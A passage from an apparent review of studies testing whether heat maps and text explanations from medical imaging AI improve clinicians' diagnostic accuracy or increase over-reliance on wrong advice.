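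The relation might have been stronger if the clinicians had carefully checked each explanation against their own reading. But the analysis left out disagreements about the diagnosis, where a poor explanation might have mattered most. Clinicians trusted the system more with explanations, but their accuracy didn't clearly rise any further.

### How to isolate the effect of a map

Suppose radiologists diagnose 80% of cases correctly on their own, and 89% when they see an AI's answer together with a heat map. The answer alone could account for the entire nine-point improvement. A study needs a condition in which readers see the AI's answer without the map to find out what the map contributes.

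The cases must also include wrong advice, because a map could make readers follow the AI more often whether it is right or wrong. Write *q* for the share of cases where the AI is right, *g* for the accuracy that the map adds in those cases and *h* for the accuracy that it takes away in the rest. Then

change in overall accuracy = *q* × *g* − (1 − *q*) × *h*

Suppose a map raises clinicians' accuracy by 4 percentage points when the AI is right and lowers it by 10 when the AI is wrong. The map then raises overall accuracy by 2.6 points in a study where the AI is right 90% of the time, but lowers it by 1.6 points in a study where the AI is right 60% of the time. Studies therefore have to report results separately for cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong. Readers can then estimate the map's effect in a particular hospital from how often the AI is right there.

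Over-reliance means following the AI's advice when it is wrong. To measure it, researchers record each reader's diagnosis before and after the advice. If a radiologist diagnoses 50 cases correctly before seeing wrong advice, then switches to the AI's answer in 15 of them, the radiologist has abandoned 30% of those correct diagnoses. Trust ratings can't provide this percentage. The same records show the opposite error, where a reader who was wrong ignores correct advice.

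Researchers sometimes treat more frequent use of the AI as a success in itself. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (2024) compared AI output with and without its reasoning for lung nodules on CT, so it included the necessary AI-only condition. The researchers expected radiologists to use the recommendations more often when they could see the reasoning. That would help patients only if the additional recommendations radiologists followed were mostly correct.

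A radiologist who reads the same scan twice may do better the second time simply because of the second look. Researchers can avoid this by assigning readers to separate groups at random, or by mixing the order of the readings and leaving several weeks between them.

Another useful control would be a map from a different patient, but these studies seldom include one. If readers did equally well with the wrong patient's map, the benefit could not come from the information in the map. It might come from the extra time they spent looking at the image.

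### Brain tumours and diabetic eye disease

Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) included an AI-only condition in *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance*. They asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans. According to Ud Din and colleagues, the surgeons judged the scans first without help, then with the AI's prediction and finally with a SmoothGrad map as well:

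| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Surgeon alone | 82.5% |
| With the AI's prediction | 87.7% |
| With the prediction and the map | 88.5% |

Seeing the model's prediction raised the surgeons' accuracy by 5.2 percentage points. Adding the map raised it by another 0.8 points, an increase that was not statistically significant. If every surgeon read every scan, there were 875 readings in each condition, so the prediction led to about 46 more correct readings and the map to about 7 more.

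When surgeons changed a decision because of the map, 31% of the changes were wrong. If they had only two grades to choose from, each change either corrected an error or created one. A net gain of 7 would then mean that the map prompted only about 18 changes in 875 readings. Surgeons saw the map only after answering twice, and people may be reluctant to revise an answer a second time. The experiment might therefore understate the effect, good or bad, of showing the map and the prediction together.

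Adding a heat map to the AI's grades made a similarly small difference in *Using a Deep Learning Algorithm and Integrated Gradients Explanation to Assist Grading for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Sayres, Taly and colleagues, 2019). Ten ophthalmologists graded photographs of the retina unaided, with the AI's grades, or with both the grades and a heat map. They detected 79.4% of cases of moderate or worse disease unaided, 87.5% with the grades, and 88.7% with the grades and map.

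Seeing both grades and maps made the ophthalmologists more accurate than reading alone for patients with retinopathy, but less accurate for patients without it. One possible reason is that a map can also show coloured spots on a healthy retina, and a reader who examines each spot closely may start to see disease there.

Other experiments in the review had similar results. Natali and colleagues (2023) found that 16 orthopaedic specialists did no better with colour-coded maps than with the AI's predictions alone. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2025) gave 28 clinicians increasingly detailed explanations for breast cancer: a confidence score, then a map of the tumour's location, then a more elaborate map. The clinicians' diagnoses were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest AI output.

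Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that grading of narrowed neck arteries at three centres improved significantly with an AI that displayed explanations during the ultrasound examination. As in the glioma experiment, though, the improvement was measured for the whole system, so it is unclear how much of it came from the map.

### When the advice is wrong

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations keep a biased model from misleading clinicians. The researchers gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how that figure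 changed with advice from a standard model and from a deliberately biased one.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Heat maps recovered only about a fifth of the accuracy that participants lost because of biased models, and that difference could be due to chance. This is striking because some maps contained an obvious warning. For example, one biased model overdiagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, and its map highlighted areas of low bone density, which is no reason to diagnose pneumonia. About two thirds of the participants didn't know that AI models could be biased in this way, so many may not have known what to look for.

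*Care to Explain* (Prinster, Mahmood and Saria, 2024) tested two kinds of explanation on 220 physicians who read chest X-rays. A "local" explanation marked the suspicious part of the patient's own X-ray, while a "global" one showed an image from another case with the same diagnosis. When the AI's advice was right, physicians made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When the advice was wrong, they were correct 23.6% of the time with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones.

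Physicians' accuracy was therefore 7.5 points higher with local explanations than with global ones when the advice was correct, and 2.5 points lower when it was wrong. By the formula above, accuracy would be higher overall with local explanations if the AI was right more than a quarter of the time. But neither kind protected physicians well from wrong advice, since about three quarters of their diagnoses were wrong when they received it. These averages don't show how many of those errors the advice caused, because the cases may also have been difficult.

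Explanation type had no detectable effect on how confident the physicians felt or how useful they found the AI. Prinster and colleagues conclude that it influenced diagnoses and trust even when the physicians weren't aware of it, so a survey of their opinions would have missed the effect. In a press release from the radiology society RSNA, which published the study, one of the researchers, Dr Yi, advised developers to consider how different forms of explanation affect reliance on the AI's advice.

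The local explanations were boxes from a simulated AI and were not computed from a model's sensitivity to the X-ray. A box clearly marks the supposed location of the finding, while a real heat map has soft edges and often some stray colour. The experiment is good evidence about the effect of pointing at a region, but it can't establish that a real map would persuade physicians as much.

The same limitation applies to a large experiment on mammograms by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023), in which 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions. Heat maps, with or without numerical information, did not reduce their reliance on incorrect suggestions. Ud Din and colleagues left the experiment out of their main analysis because the researchers had designed the explanations by hand. They also cite an eye-tracking study by Nagendran and colleagues (2024), which found that physicians didn't look at explanations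 any more when the AI's advice was unsafe. If that holds for heat maps in radiology, a map may fail to prevent an error because the reader doesn't examine it when the advice is wrong.

### Geneticists and photographs of faces

Sümer, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, combined computed maps, wrong advice and an AI-only group in one experiment. Many genetic syndromes affect the face in recognisable ways. The researchers asked 31 medical geneticists to assign each of 18 photographs to one of five syndromes or to "unaffected". They chose the photographs so that the AI was right on 12 and wrong on 6.

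Each geneticist first classified a photograph without help, then saw it again with the AI's probabilities. One group also saw a saliency map and a chart of how much the eyes, nose and mouth contributed to the prediction. The table shows the average change from the first answer to the second. Confidence is on a scale from −2 to 2.

| | AI only (18 geneticists) | AI and map (13 geneticists) |
|---|---|---|
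| Accuracy, AI right | +19.0 points | +14.6 points |
| Accuracy, AI wrong | −21.3 points | −20.5 points |
| Confidence, AI right | +0.30 | +0.41 |
| Confidence, AI wrong | −0.06 | −0.15 |

The map didn't make the geneticists more accurate, and wrong advice from the AI did about as much harm with the map as without it. But geneticists who saw the map gained more confidence when the AI was right and lost more when it was wrong. This could help in a clinic, where a less confident doctor might order a genetic test before settling on a diagnosis, an option the experiment didn't allow. However, the groups were small and the differences may be due to chance.

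This study reports unfavourable opinions of saliency maps, although Ud Din and colleagues cite it as an example of favourable ones. On a scale from −2 (not useful) to 2 (very useful), the maps averaged −0.44, and 36% of the scores were −2. In written comments, 9 of 13 geneticists in the AI-only group called the tool helpful, compared with 3 of 11 in the map group. Two geneticists in the map group said they hadn't known how to use the maps, even though the survey began with a tutorial.

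Such a map can be hard to interpret, as happened with one photograph of a patient with Kabuki syndrome. The AI gave a different syndrome a probability of 89.5%, and the map highlighted the eyebrows, which can be characteristic of Kabuki syndrome. Accuracy on this photograph fell further in the map group than in the AI-only group, though confidence in the wrong answer was lower. An expert who knew about the eyebrows might have taken the map as a reason to reject the AI's answer, but the expert who reviewed the case for the researchers suggested that many clinicians may not know about them and that the highlighting may have been a distraction.

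### A heat map before the AI's answer

Most studies show the map together with the AI's answer or after it. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, reversed the order. They recruited 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones, who judged whether X-rays of the arm and hand showed any abnormality. The participants answered first without help, then after seeing a heat map, and again after learning the AI's diagnosis and its percentage confidence. These are the results for examinations that did show an abnormality:

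| Group | Before any AI feedback | After the heat map | After the AI's diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 63.3% | 50.7% | 59.9% |
| Qualified radiographers | 68.4% | 64.5% | 84.8% |

Accuracy, averaged over the two groups, fell from 65.9% to 57.6% after participants saw the heat map, a statistically significant drop, and rose to 72.4% after they saw the diagnosis. A likely reason for the drop is that participants couldn't know what the map was supposed to explain. A model that finds an X-ray normal can also produce a map with a hot spot. If the colour lay away from a fracture, a student might have concluded that the suspicious line in the bone didn't matter.

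Students also said more often than radiographers that the heat map had changed their mind (23.5% against 14.3%). This suggests that less experienced readers are more easily swayed, although it doesn't show which way each of them changed.

The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations, which Rainey and colleagues accepted because they wanted to study a poorly performing system. On a scale from 0 to 5, trust fell from 4.1 to 3.4 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among radiographers during the study. This is a sensible reaction to an AI that was wrong 43% of the time. Even so, the participants' accuracy dropped by 4.8 points on the examinations where the AI was wrong.

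The conditions were very different from clinical practice. Each participant received only three examinations, and about 43% of participants used a mobile phone, where a thin fracture line is easy to miss. Overall accuracy before any feedback was only 52%, little better than guessing between two answers. The results are a reason not to show a heat map on its own, but the effect could be much larger or smaller at a proper workstation.

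### A very large improvement on lung CT

*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (Nady, Salem and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most favourable results. Three radiologists read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM maps and then with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% (about 30 errors) to 99.9% (about one error), and reading time fell by about a quarter.

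The study design doesn't show whether the maps caused this improvement. Nady and colleagues describe no condition in which the radiologists saw the model's answer without a map. The readings with maps always came second, so the radiologists had already seen every image once, which could explain both the higher accuracy and the faster reading. The paper doesn't mention a break between the two readings.

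The radiologists also had hardly any wrong advice to resist, because the final model in the first experiment classified 905 of the 912 test images correctly. If the maps revealed the model's answers, for example by staying blank on normal images, a radiologist could have scored 99.2% by following them.

The evidence is weaker than the number of images suggests, because they came from only 24 patients, with 38 images each. A radiologist who recognised that several images belonged to one patient could give them all the same answer. A better test would count each patient once, include more wrong predictions and show a separate group of radiologists only the AI's answer.

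### Who supplies the meaning

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) gives a general reason to expect disappointing results. Its argument starts from a limit described earlier, that a heat map shows which region mattered but not which feature of that region.

The reader has to fill that gap, and people tend to assume that the model used the same feature they would have. A radiologist who sees hazy lung under the red colour concludes that the model recognised pneumonia. The map then seems to confirm the diagnosis, although the radiologist supplied the medical reasoning. This assumption is especially risky because wrong predictions usually come with maps that mark a plausible part of the chest, as the study of new hospitals found.

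Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that a map can't justify trust in an individual prediction. They recommend relying instead on thorough testing in different hospitals and groups of patients. Doctors already prescribe some medicines without fully understanding how they work, because trials have shown that the medicines are effective. The argument doesn't rule out developers using explanations to look for faults in a model.

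The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues only partly supports this conclusion. The theory predicts that readers will see a good reason in an ambiguous map. The highlighted bones weren't ambiguous, and a reader who thought about them should have rejected the advice. Clinicians can therefore read too much into a plausible map or overlook the warning in an implausible one. Better training might help with the second problem, but it can't solve the first because it adds no information to the map.

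Defenders of heat maps reply that the argument expects too much of them. Radiologists already work with imperfect pictures, such as ultrasound images full of artefacts, and learn which features to ignore. A trained reader could treat a heat map as a suggestion to look again at one place, then judge for themselves what is there. For this use, the map only has to direct attention to something worth seeing, not explain the model's reasoning.

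There is some evidence that marking the correct location of a finding helps physicians. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), physicians reviewed eight chest X-rays with written advice, with or without marks showing where the finding was. The marks helped those who weren't specialists in the task. However, experts had verified that all the advice was correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether physicians would follow wrong advice. It is also weak evidence about maps that often miss the disease, as many do for small findings.

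The claim about training remains largely untested. A direct test would randomly assign radiologists to take or skip a course on the limits of heat maps, then show both groups cases with correct advice, wrong advice and deliberately misplaced maps. If the course worked, the trained group would reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the correct advice.

Changing how clinicians receive the advice may be as important as training them. Ud Din and colleagues found only two studies where explanations clearly improved safety, both by Cabitza and colleagues, and both made the reader do more of the thinking. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis instead of a single answer. In the other, 16 clinicians compared the patient with similar cases. Both groups were small, but the approach addresses Ghassemi and colleagues' objection, because a reader who must weigh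 two competing explanations can't just accept the first plausible one.

### Explanations in words

A text explanation can name the feature the AI is supposed to have found, such as a "hazy area at the base of the left lung", while a heat map can only show where it is. A 2026 trial from LMU Munich gave 101 radiologists diagnoses from a large language model, with different kinds of text explanation. The radiologists diagnosed more accurately when they saw step-by-step reasoning than when they saw only the model's answer. The trial didn't include heat maps, so it doesn't show that text works better than a map.

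*Fool Me Once* (2024) reports an experiment in which 85 healthcare practitioners assessed chest X-rays with an AI that explained its findings through saliency maps, text or both. Text alone led to significant over-reliance, and adding a saliency map reduced it. A fluent medical sentence may sound like a colleague's opinion, while a map gives the reader something to check against the X-ray. Like a map, text may also be unfaithful, since a model can write a sensible sentence that has nothing to do with how it reached its answer.

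The researchers also scored how much correct information each explanation contained. Good explanations helped when the AI was right, and poor explanations of correct answers made performance worse. But when the AI was wrong, correct explanations misled participants into agreeing with it. For example, an AI might accurately describe a hazy area in the left lung but wrongly attribute it to pneumonia when the cause is heart failure. A clinician who checks the description and finds it accurate might then accept the diagnosis too.
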